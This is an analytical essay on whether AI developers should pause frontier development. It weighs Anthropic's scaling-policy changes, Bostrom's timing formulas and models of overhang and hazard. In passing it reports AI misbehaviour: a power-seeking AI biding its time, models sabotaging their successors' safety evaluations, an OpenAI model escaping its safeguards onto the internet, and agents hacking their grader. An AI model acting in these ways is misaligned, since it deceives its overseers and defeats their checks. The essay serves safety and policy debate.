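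Karnofsky, who stressed that he wasn't speaking for Anthropic, said that if he ran an AI company he would not set a capability threshold for pausing. In his view, even a very capable AI is no reason to pause if there is a strong case that it isn't trying to take over. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would stop and do safety research instead. In cases between these, he would ask whether a pause would lead other companies and governments to take the danger seriously, or whether they would laugh and carry on racing.

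This fits the arithmetic above, in which a halt does good mainly by changing what others do. But it has two weaknesses. First, the clear signs may never come. Karnofsky himself told Wiblin that the best strategy for an AI that wanted power might be to do nothing wrong and wait while people put it in charge of more and more. Second, if every company waits for evidence that the others would follow before it stops, none of them will find out whether the others would.

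Carlsmith also thinks Anthropic might one day be right to drop out of frontier AI development unilaterally. The hard part is specifying what conditions would justify this, which readers asked him to do.

The same inputs give a rough answer if we assume that a public halt would produce the net gain of 5 points whether or not alignment was tractable. In case A, stopping would leave the risk 2.1 points higher than carrying on. In case B, carrying on would leave it about 4.2 points higher than stopping. A developer that can't tell which case it is in should therefore stop if it thinks case B is more than about a third likely, even if it isn't convinced that safe development is impossible.

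### A promise on paper

The plan also depends on the developer keeping its promise to stop. In case B, even if a public halt would bring the full 5-point gain, entry lowers the expected risk only if the developer is at least 46% likely to halt. Anthropic's record shows that such a promise is hard to write and even harder to keep.

In September 2023, the first version of Anthropic's scaling policy set out AI Safety Levels, each a package of safeguards for models of a certain capability. The levels implicitly required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky hoped that people who disagreed about pausing immediately could still agree to pause under certain conditions. One reader objected that Anthropic's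 policy didn't explain how long a pause would last or what would end it.

Anthropic's policy always contained an exception, which at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe by scaling recklessly. GovAI points out that the second version widened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. That could easily happen in a close race.

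In May 2025, Anthropic also amended a footnote so that its third-level security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, according to its published version history (Anthropic, 2026). It activated that level of safeguards the same month. The company called the revision minor, and it may have been, but a developer that writes its own rules can revise them when they are about to take effect.

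Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the highest standards alone. For example, it said that the toughest security standard from RAND, a research institute, is "currently not possible" to meet and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had also found that its thresholds were much less clear than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

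A promise to pause can make this uncertainty worse. A company that would have to stop after declaring that a model has reached a threshold has a strong reason not to declare it. GovAI counts this among Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise, and concludes that dropping it openly was better than keeping a promise the company would not honour. GovAI had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz also preferred an open retreat to a silent one, though he thought Anthropic was giving up on hard commitments.

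Karnofsky took significant responsibility for the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he wrote that Anthropic could always have revised the policy, but accepted that the company was to blame for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". In the discussion of the piece, one critic recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding in this way. Some of them had contrasted it with vaguer promises not to advance AI capabilities, and told the critic to hold the company to it. People who relied on that assurance when they judged Anthropic's entry into the race were counting on the company to stop, which it no longer promises to do.

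In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. That is true of any company.

### The threshold arrives

Anthropic's current policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, meaning two years of progress in one, and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. For example, if a normal year of progress is equivalent to making models 9 times larger, a year at double the rate would be equivalent to making them 81 times larger.

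On 10 November 2026, days after METR published its findings on the company's acceleration, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic based the decision on future models and the overall rate of progress. The announcement is therefore consistent with a document from the day before, which concluded, with some uncertainty, that the newest released model did not meet the threshold by itself.

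Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy calls for ambitious security projects, complete records of important development work, tests of Claude's alignment and a report reviewed by at least one outside expert. Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including a strong argument that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, but does not commit to meeting that standard alone. On 2 December Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of the policy as current.

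The company did slow down, however. It delayed its next pre-training run by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. It is moving more than 100 people to safety and security, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei said he could extend the pre-training delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

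Amodei presented the delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, but only after one of them got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Companies therefore sometimes hold back without a written rule forcing them to, which is a reason to trust a developer's judgement, at least over short periods. But Amodei called even six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If six weeks seems like such a large sacrifice, it is hard to believe that a company would voluntarily delay for ten years.

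### Who would lose by stopping?

Investors didn't object to the short delay. Anthropic's shares, which had been listed for less than two weeks, rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors would probably react very differently to news that the company was leaving the frontier for good, since its value depends on selling better models in future.

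Many of the people who would have to make that decision own shares too. Karnofsky has a large financial stake through his wife, and he acknowledges in the interview with Wiblin that nobody could see him as independent no matter where he worked. Carlsmith accepted shares when he joined, partly so he could donate more and partly for his family, security and freedom to choose later work. He plans to arrange his life so he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose their value, and to give them up if he later decides he should. One critic thought that anyone whose evaluation might halt a model shouldn't stand to lose a fortune if it does.

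An employee replied that he had never noticed the value of his shares affecting his advice. The critic could answer that people often don't notice their biases. But the employee also thought that his friends, status and secure job influenced him more than the shares did, and he may be right. Paying safety staff entirely in cash would remove the conflict of interest created by shares, but not these other influences.

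Some employees have pledged much of their equity to charity, and the company has matched such gifts, at up to three to one for early staff. These employees have less to gain personally from a higher share price, but they still want the company to do well so that their shares can fund good causes. Owning shares can even help an employee argue for stopping, because colleagues find the argument more persuasive from someone who would also lose money.

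Even someone with no shares in the developer could find it hard to say when to stop, because the danger may grow gradually. Suppose each new model adds a 1% chance of catastrophe and brings large benefits. Each one might look worth the risk, especially if a rival is about to build something similar, but after ten models the total chance is almost 10%.

One remedy is to reverse the burden of proof, so that the developer stops unless it can show that the next model is safe. It would then stop when test results were uncertain, instead of debating what they meant. Anthropic did something similar on a smaller scale when it put stronger safeguards in place without knowing whether its models had passed a threshold. Another remedy is a delay that starts automatically. Because the 14-day wait begins without anyone declaring an emergency, nobody has a reason to ignore one. Two weeks is very short,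 but the company could extend the wait.

Outsiders can also make it harder to hide a reason for stopping. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep Anthropic to its public mission, can now request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing its risks with those of competitors, the trust and the board must approve the report. The outside evaluators who work inside the company may notice problems that a written report leaves out. But reviewing a report doesn't give anyone the power to halt a training run, and the public still depends mostly on the company's leaders to do that.

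### Keeping the model indoors

A developer unwilling to stop might build a dangerous model but not release it. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen sources described a widening gap between what the models can do and how well people can control them. Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can* that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, offer outsiders only narrower products, or stop training stronger models.

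Keeping a model internal has advantages. Criminals can't use it through an ordinary account, and the company has time to improve its safeguards before it sells anything. With less to sell, the company may also attract less investment into the AI race.

But Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Spies could still steal it. It could also do harm from inside the company, and Anthropic considers AI companies the most likely place for sabotage in the near term, because models there may be able to influence both the training of their successors and the evidence used to judge whether those successors are safe.

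Internal use therefore doesn't make *p* zero in the formula. A developer that uses TAI only internally has still built it, so its risk of catastrophe counts in full. If the model is weaker but good at AI research, using it inside the company brings TAI closer. Secrecy may also make a joint pause less likely, since the public and politicians can't react to abilities they have never seen. For internal use to count as stopping, the developer would have to keep the model away from capabilities research as well as from customers, and let outsiders verify this.

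## What does waiting cost the people alive today?

The calculations so far include only the risk of catastrophe, so a delay counts as harmless unless it raises that risk. But about 170,000 people die every day, and a trustworthy superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill most of them. If it could prevent all these deaths, about 62 million people would die because of a one-year delay, and about 7 million because of a six-week delay.

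The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work persuaded many people to worry about human extinction, tries to measure what people alive today would lose if superintelligence were delayed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper of February 2026. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but may also die while waiting for a better surgeon. Bostrom takes a *person-affecting* view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves the *impersonal* view, which also counts everyone who might live later, for future work. His results therefore concern what would be good for people now alive, which may differ from what would be right overall.

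### Now or never

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a safe superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average.

Let *x* be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching now gives each person an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years of life, and never launching gives 40. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if 1 − *x* is more than 40/1,400, or *x* is below about 97%. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. On Bostrom's assumptions, launching at those odds would still raise life expectancy from 40 years to 700.

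The 97% depends on how many years superintelligence would add to people's lives and on who would get them. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the highest tolerable risk would be 33%. If only one person in a hundred received the 1,400 years and everyone else lived out the usual 40, the average would be about 54 years and the highest tolerable risk would be 25%.

The comparison also leaves out the option of launching later. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, November 2026) argues against any pause because it would scare investors and progress would be hard to restart. The post uses one of Bostrom's lines, that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Comparing launching now with never launching would be right if a pause became permanent, but for a temporary pause we need to know how long it is worth waiting.

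### How long should the patient wait?

Let *m0* be the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence (1/40) and *m1* the yearly chance after a successful launch (1/1,400). Let *P* be the current risk that a launch kills everyone, and suppose that safety research reduces this risk at a proportional rate of *L* a year. Waiting a little longer has three effects on a person's expected years of life, given here as rates per year of waiting:

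- The launch becomes safer, which adds *LP*/*m1*.
- The person may die before the launch and lose what it was worth, which subtracts *m0*(1 − *P*)/*m1*.
- The person lives through the wait itself, which adds 1.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gains exceed the loss. Multiplying everything by *m1* and rearranging, that is true as long as

*P* > (*m0* − *m1*)/(*m0* + *L*)

People should therefore wait until the risk has fallen to the level on the right, and then launch. If the risk starts at *P0*, the wait is (1/*L*) × ln[*P0*(*m0* + *L*)/(*m0* − *m1*)] years. The appendix to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has the same formula. Starting from a risk of 90%, it gives:

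| Rate at which risk falls (*L*) | Launch when risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.6% | 6 years |
| 0.05 | 32% | 20 years |
| 0.01 | 69% | 26 years |
| 0.002 | 89.9% | under 4 months |

The wait is short at one end of the table because fast research soon makes the danger small, and at the other because research is so slow that waiting barely reduces the danger while people die. At *L* = 0.01 and a risk of 90%, waiting a year cuts the risk by 0.9 percentage points. The person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, but since the launch had only a 10% chance of working, this reduces their chance of living to see a successful launch by only 0.25 points. At *L* = 0.002 the gain falls to 0.18 points, and the gain and loss almost balance once we add the value of the extra year itself.

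Bostrom's table of waiting times gives progress as the share of the risk removed each year, so its row for 50% a year corresponds to *L* = 0.69, not 0.5. All but one of its entries match the formula. For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the formula gives 31.4 years, but the table lists 14.3, the same as its neighbouring entry for a starting risk of 80%. This looks like a copying error, but it more than halves the wait in the case where alignment is both very hard and very slow.

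### If alignment is decades away

Bostrom concludes that the best delays are usually modest, and that long ones make sense only when the risk is very high and progress is neither fast nor negligible. But people who think alignment is decades away believe they are in that situation. In case A, where alignment is tractable, the risk starts at 30% and falls by 3 percentage points a year, and the formula gives a wait of about four years. In case B, the risk starts at 90% and falls by half a point a year, and the wait is about 22 years.

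After those 22 years the risk would still be 79%, yet launching would be the best choice under the formula. This is because the formula assumes that research always removes the same small fraction of the remaining risk. Someone who expects a breakthrough after decades of serial work would instead expect the risk to barely move for a long time and then drop sharply.

Suppose a 30-year pause would cut the risk from 90% to 20%, as a long pause does in case B. Launching at once gives people an expected 140 years of life. With the pause, just under half of them survive to see the launch on Bostrom's assumptions, but the launch is eight times as likely to go well, and their life expectancy rises to 550 years. Even if the pause might leave the risk unchanged, it would be better for people now alive as long as it had more than about an 11% chance of success. So a person can care only about existing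 people and still favour a very long pause.

If research achieves nothing, people who want to maximise their life expectancy should launch immediately when the risk is below 97% and never launch when it is above. Somebody who puts the risk at 99% and sees no prospect of progress therefore agrees with the strictest campaigners for a ban, even without counting future generations. The right delay depends heavily on the rate of progress during a pause, so any estimate of it is only as good as the estimate of *L*. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reaches a similar condition for a single lab, in which an extra month is worth taking only if the lab learns enough from it.

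The formula also overstates how many people would die in the first years of waiting. At a constant death rate of 1/40, 200 million people would die next year, more than three times the actual number. The actual rate is about 0.8%, because the world's population is fairly young. With that rate, the risk below which people should launch immediately drops from 32% to about 12% at *L* = 0.05, and from 69% to about 40% at *L* = 0.01. This correction matters most for short pauses, because the death rate will rise as today's people age.

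### Impatience, better lives and the worst off

The figures so far weight all years of life equally. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3%, so that a year counts for less the further off it is. This impatience makes people want superintelligence later, because they have less to gain from it. The 1,400 years of life it could give them count as about 33, and the 40 years they already have count as about 18, so the longer life is worth less than twice as much. With no safety progress, the highest tolerable risk falls from 97% to 44%.

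He then supposes that life after superintelligence would be twice as good, which makes people keener to launch. Finally, he allows for extra years being worth less to someone who already has many. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die on the spot. Each row of this table adds one assumption to the row above:

| Version | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year | 80% risk, falling 10% a year |
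|---|---|---|---|
| Plain life expectancy | launch now | 14 years | 14 years |
| With 3% discounting | 29 years | 76 years | 16 years |
| Life twice as good afterwards | launch now | 27 years | 11 years |
| Extra years worth less and less | 4 years | 32 years | 13 years |

These choices hardly affect the best delay when research is reasonably fast, but when it is slow they change it from zero to 29 years, or from 14 years to 76. Bostrom's finding that modest delays are best is therefore least reliable if alignment will take decades.

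The best launch date also depends on how many years a person has left to live. Under the formula, with *L* = 0.05 and a starting risk of 90%, someone with 10 years left should prefer a launch after 6 years, when the risk is 66%, while someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait 26 years, until the risk is 24%. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier date, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Poor countries have younger populations, but their people still have fewer years left on average.

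If we gave priority to the young, on the grounds that a person who has had seventy good years has had a full life, the best delay would be considerably longer. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because old people don't seem to see their lives this way. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

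### Hurry first, then pause

Like Larsen and colleagues, Bostrom expects a year of safety research to achieve more late in AI development, especially once a finished system exists. In one of his examples, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first few months after the system is finished, then at 25% for a year, then at 5%, and eventually at 2%. If the system is ready now, the best pause in this example lasts 1.3 years when the initial risk is 50% and 6.3 years when it is 80%.

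If people could also choose when the system was ready, they would often want it sooner. In a version where the system would normally take 20 years to build and the initial risk is 50%, they would do best to build it immediately and launch it after 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But a company that builds the dangerous system sooner, with rivals a few months behind, speeds up development without providing the pause before launch.

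Testing can work better than a fixed delay because people can launch after good results and keep waiting after bad ones. In one of Bostrom's examples, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and cuts the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. The improvement is small because he assumes crude tests, which can distinguish a terrible system from a decent one but not a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

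Another reason to wait would be medicine that extends life without superintelligence. Bostrom reckons that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would cause no more deaths than a delay of less than ten years does now. Some readers complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, and that he ignores the possibility of freezing the dying so that doctors can revive them later. He agreed that progress on either would justify a longer wait, but pointed out that medical research on ageing has been slow and that hardly anyone chooses to be frozen.

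Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could be worse than none. It might come too early and use up the public's patience, push the work into secret military projects, or become permanent. He therefore says his calculations do not by themselves support any policy.

### Does the patient get a say?

This disclaimer did not satisfy the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the greatest influences on his thinking about AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a kind of deniability clause. He expects readers to conclude that humanity should hurry, while Bostrom can reply to critics that he was only exploring one moral view. When a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* predicted that people would quote the paper this way, Bostrom admitted that this was plausible. He said he would not defend the person-affecting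 view as the correct one, but thought it deserved a place among several, like one party in a parliament.

Häggström mainly objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He would require agreement from a solid majority of the world's population, but not from everyone, since that would amount to a ban. He doubts that a majority would agree. If you asked ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, he expects most would reject even 1% and wonder about your sanity.

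Bostrom answered a similar objection by saying that in the surgery example the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the odds can help. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't justify a company acting on the result. Even a surgeon who is right about the odds needs consent from a patient who is awake, and developing frontier AI would expose people who refuse the risk along with those who accept it.

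Another reader noticed a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can also be read as the share of humanity that dies. On that reading, his simplest calculation treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as no worse than certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the certain killing monstrous, yet the gamble seems worse, because it would probably leave no one to carry on. Bostrom replied that he never meant to show that a 97% risk was acceptable, only that a launch would raise life expectancy at any risk up to that level. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may be worse than letting a technology advance, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. But his reply does not explain why humanity's survival should count for nothing.

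Many people alive today care about future generations. Bostrom argued that wishes about relatives roughly cancel out, because grandparents want more time for their grandchildren, while the young want a cure in time for their parents. He accepted that a wish for the world not to end is different and that he had not analysed it. One commenter doubted that such wishes are strong, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not see extinction as uniquely bad. But even a weak wish can justify a much longer wait. If the risk from launching starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, people who want to maximise their own life expectancy should launch after about 9 years, when the risk is 32%, and can expect 774 years of life. If they would give up a tenth of those years for the sake of future generations, they could wait 22 years, when the risk is 16%.

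### People who do not exist yet

There is a serious argument for the person-affecting view. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* defends a version that judges an act by whether any particular person could object to it out of self-interest. A drowning stranger could object if you walked past, but if you never create a happy person, nobody exists to object. The difficulty is that, by the same reasoning, human extinction is bad only because of what it does to the people who die.

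On the impersonal view, extinction also destroys everything that would have come later. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that cutting the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a ten-million-year delay would lose 1% of that future, which is about as much as we would gain by raising the chance of having that future by one percentage point. The deaths of people now alive hardly affect the result, because they are so few compared with everyone who might follow. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom also called it crucial to give a superintelligence human-friendly motivations, since it might become too powerful to stop.

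The impersonal view also reduces the medical harm of delay in another way. *Life Extension versus Replacement* (2008) explains that if only total welfare and its equal distribution matter, it makes no difference in itself whether good years go to one long life or to several shorter ones. A pause would still let people die whom medicine could have saved, but new people would be born in the meantime. On this view their happiness counts just as much, which many people will find a cold way to think about a dying parent.

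Humanity can die while it waits too, and for that we can reuse the earlier formula. *Differential technological development*, an older model from the charity evaluator GiveWell, starts from a survey at a conference of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median participant saw a 19% chance of extinction by 2100, 5 points of it from AI. The other 14 points, spread over 85 years, come to about 0.16% a year. Putting this in place of *m0*, and assuming as GiveWell did that safe AI would remove the other dangers, gives the following waits from a risk of 90%:

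| Rate at which risk falls (*L*) | Best wait for existing people | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 years | 11 years |
| 0.05 | 20 years | 67 years |
| 0.01 | 26 years | 188 years |
| 0.002 | under 4 months | 353 years |

If safety research is fast, waiting for years and then launching is best both for someone who counts only existing people and for someone who wants humanity to survive. They could support the same ten-year pause despite their ethical disagreement, because the best launch date depends mostly on the speed of research. If research is very slow, the date depends almost entirely on the ethical premise. With *L* at 0.002, the first person should launch within months at a risk of 90%, and the second should wait for centuries.

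The impersonal view does not always favour delay, however. GiveWell's figures imply that each year without safe AI adds about 0.16 percentage points of extinction risk from other causes, so a year's delay has to cut AI risk by more than that. The half-point reduction per year in case B is enough, but a pause in which researchers learned nothing would do harm. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that faster technological progress in general usually makes an eventual catastrophe less likely, because it shortens the time humanity spends at each dangerous stage and because richer societies are willing to sacrifice more for safety. But this result applies to progress that speeds up every field equally, not to a race that advances AI capabilities faster than alignment. The paper also acknowledges that acceleration can raise the risk when it adds to the danger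 directly.

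## Would the extra time be used well, or could a pause backfire?

The case for a pause has so far assumed that alignment research would continue while capabilities stopped advancing, and that development would then resume from the same point. Critics think alignment researchers would have little worth studying during a pause, and that AI might leap forward when the pause ended. If they are right, a pause could lead to deaths and still leave the world less safe.

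### Does safety research need stronger models?

In 2023, when GPT-4 was the strongest public model, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would interrupt the usual cycle of finding a model's faults and fixing them in the next one. During a pause, Belrose reasoned, researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4, which companies could already align fairly well.

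As evidence, Belrose pointed to the years before 2020. Researchers then had no model that resembled a general intelligence, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led much of the theoretical work, later admitted that its efforts had failed. Belrose expected a pause to bring back those conditions, in which plausible but mistaken ideas become widely accepted because no experiment can refute them.

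Belrose was also more optimistic about alignment than most supporters of a pause. Belrose argued that most children grow up reasonably kind even though nobody can adjust the individual connections in their brains, while engineers can read and adjust every connection in an artificial neural network. Belrose also thought that training would almost surely weaken any secret plan to kill people, because such a plan does nothing to improve the model's scores. But training favours whatever scores well, which can include cheating, as shown by the OpenAI agents that tried to hack into their grader.

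The historical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because there were few alignment researchers in 2015 and they had no strong models to study. During a pause today, a much larger field could study the models of late 2026.

Amodei agrees with Belrose about 2023 but calls today's models a "gold mine" of insight. This is a reason for optimism, but it isn't an estimate of how much a year of studying them would improve safety.

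The objection has some force against a very long pause, because researchers would eventually run out of useful things to learn from existing models. One forum commenter imagined that safety methods had a 25% chance of failing with each new generation of models. Researchers would then have to test the methods on each generation, which favours several pauses at rising levels of capability over one long pause at the first. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, also prefers rules that apply anew at every stage to a single pause after which the race resumes.

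Another commenter replied that a method which needs checking on every new generation of models doesn't solve the problem, because one unnoticed failure might leave no chance to recover. On this view, a pause should be used to find principles that researchers can trust in advance. If the missing work is mostly theory, as Soares believes, researchers may not need stronger models for it. But they would have few ways to find out that a theory was wrong, which was Belrose's complaint about the years before 2020.

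### What piles up during a pause

Belrose's other main fear was an *overhang*, a stock of computing power and ideas that builds up during a pause and that developers can use all at once when it ends. AI might then advance as far in one training run as it otherwise would over several years. Belrose thought such sudden jumps accounted for almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment, because they leave no chance to align AI one step at a time.

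The size of the overhang depends on which inputs keep growing. The computing power used to train AI has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. An estimate that Carlsmith cites implies that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. If both trends continued wherever nobody stopped them, a two-year pause would end like this:

| What the pause freezes | Growth in effective computing power |
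|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 128-fold |
| Training runs and the supply of chips | 8-fold |
| Training runs and research on algorithms | 16-fold |
| All three | none |

Without a pause, the same 128-fold growth would have happened over two years, but developers would have trained several models along the way and could have learned from each. A freeze on training alone removes those intermediate models without stopping the growth, yet it is politically the easiest kind of pause. Belrose noted that most proposals in 2023 left chip research alone, since people use the same chips for games and science.

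The table probably overstates the danger. Developers need large experiments to improve their algorithms, and they buy chips largely because they expect to train better models. A long pause would discourage both algorithmic research and chip purchases. But if companies could still sell access to their existing models, they might keep buying chips to serve customers, and they could later use those chips to train new models.

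Developers can also use an overhang only as fast as the rules let them, so owning enough chips for a leap would matter little if they had to raise capabilities in small steps. Belrose accepted that ending a pause gradually would help, but expected a hasty or haphazard end because the decision would become a political fight largely unrelated to the state of safety research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) similarly warns that if an international agreement collapsed, idle computing power would be "dry tinder" that could lead to a very fast takeoff. To address this, it proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's computing power.

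In 2023, Belrose expected progress to be gradual unless a pause disrupted it. But AI now helps to build its successors, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that progress is speeding up without a pause. Critics of a pause therefore have to show that the jump after it would be worse than the one that may be coming anyway.

Governments might also panic and choose a bad kind of pause. In *Should we pace AI self-improvement* (2026), Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, give the example of a proposed ban on AI data centres. They object that it would also stop people from using new computing power for economic growth or social problems. Yet such a ban would limit the stock of chips, which a ban on training alone would not. Fist and Khan would prefer to move people and computing power out of the riskiest automated AI research and into safety, defences against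 cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and wider use of existing AI.

### The danger of waiting and the danger of moving

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan distinguishes two dangers of AI. *State hazard* is the danger per month of having a model of a given capability. *Step hazard* is the danger of each advance to a stronger one. A dam above a town poses similar dangers. It might burst in any month, and the higher the water, the greater the danger. Raising the water is also dangerous in itself, because each extra metre may expose a new weak spot, however slowly the water rises. Safety knowledge lowers both hazards, as strengthening the dam would.

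Let *h* be the state hazard, *k* the step hazard per unit of capability, *v* the speed at which capability rises, and *S* the stock of safety knowledge. The total hazard per month is:

(*h* + *kv*) × e^(−*S*)

The hazard halves each time *S* rises by about 0.7. During a pause, *v* is zero, so only state hazard remains, but the dangerous steps still lie ahead. A pause therefore helps mainly by giving researchers time to raise *S* before developers take those steps.

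Gan applies this to the same 18-month scenario as in the racing model, which runs from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%, which corresponds to monthly hazards that add up to 1.386. In this scenario, a lab normally puts 5% of its computing power into safety research, and each month of that research removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

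A month's pause at the start of the period removes about 0.119 of later hazard and adds about 0.002 during the wait. The net reduction of 0.117 lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. If the lab moves the computing power freed by the pause into safety research, it learns more than twice as fast. The net reduction is then 0.255, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 68%.

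A one-month pause becomes less valuable as capability rises, and its value turns negative at about month 16. By then, the current model is already dangerous to have around, and there is little future hazard left for new knowledge to reduce. It is also easy to wait too long, because three-quarters of the hazard comes in the last three months.

### What should the freed computing power do?

In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 63% if the lab uses all its computing power to serve customers, and to about 20% if it moves the freed computing power into safety research.

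The exact starting date matters much less, provided the pause comes early enough. Larsen and colleagues argued that time is worth more later, when better AI can help with the research, and the AI Futures Project agrees. But later research also protects against fewer dangerous steps, because some have already been taken. Gan finds that pausing at once is best even if safety research becomes three times as productive over the period, as long as early knowledge still applies to later models. If productivity triples but half of that knowledge is lost along the way, the best time to start is month nine, which leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

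A pause is easiest to enforce if companies must use all their computing power to serve customers, but that leaves none for safety research. Inspectors can check compliance with this rule more easily than they can tell safety research from capabilities research. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests such a pause only as a stopgap. Later, companies might have to use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, and publish the results and most of the code. A company would then gain little by disguising capabilities work as safety work, because its rivals could use it too. But it might also avoid studying its newest and most secret models, from which researchers may learn the most.

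In Gan's most cautious plan, the lab puts all its computing power into safety research for a year, then follows its original development schedule a year late. The growth that creates an overhang has by then quadrupled the lab's computing power, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest stays on safety.

This plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe even if safety research is only 69% as productive as the scenario assumes. That is the lowest productivity at which the plan keeps the danger within a fixed monthly limit. Customers would lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. The percentage is small, even though they would get nothing for the first 30 months, because the lab's services become so much more valuable later.

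Most of this safety work continues after the pause, so a lab that returns to its usual practice after a year gives up part of the benefit. If research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the chance of catastrophe is 2% when the lab keeps its spare computing power on safety after the first year, and 9% when it goes back to giving safety its usual 5%.

The 18 months and the 75% are example numbers from the AI Futures Project, which described itself as highly uncertain. The group also guessed that strict limits on risk could lower the chance of catastrophe to around 40% while the US stayed ahead of China. Gan treated that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and worked backwards to find how productive safety research would have to be to produce it. Because the model takes as given that slowing down would help a lot, it can't show that a pause would work. It is more useful for exploring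 what happens if that judgement is wrong.

### If safety research is ten times slower

To keep the danger within Gan's monthly limit, researchers must make the final model about 57 times safer, which takes nearly six halvings of its hazard. With all the lab's computing power on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. If research is less productive, the time grows in proportion:

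| Productivity of safety research | Minimum time with all computing power on safety | Later hazard removed by one such year |
|---|---|---|
| As in the scenario | 17 months | 94% |
| Half | 34 months | 76% |
| A tenth | 14 years | 25% |
| A twentieth | 29 years | 13% |

People who think alignment is decades away in effect place the world in one of the last two rows, where a one-year pause would achieve little by itself. If research is a tenth as productive and the models are as dangerous as in the scenario, a year spent entirely on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from about 99% at full speed to about 97%.

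Even that may overstate the benefit of a short pause, because the model, like Bostrom's formula, assumes that research reduces the hazard steadily. If alignment depends on a late breakthrough, the first year might not reduce the hazard at all.

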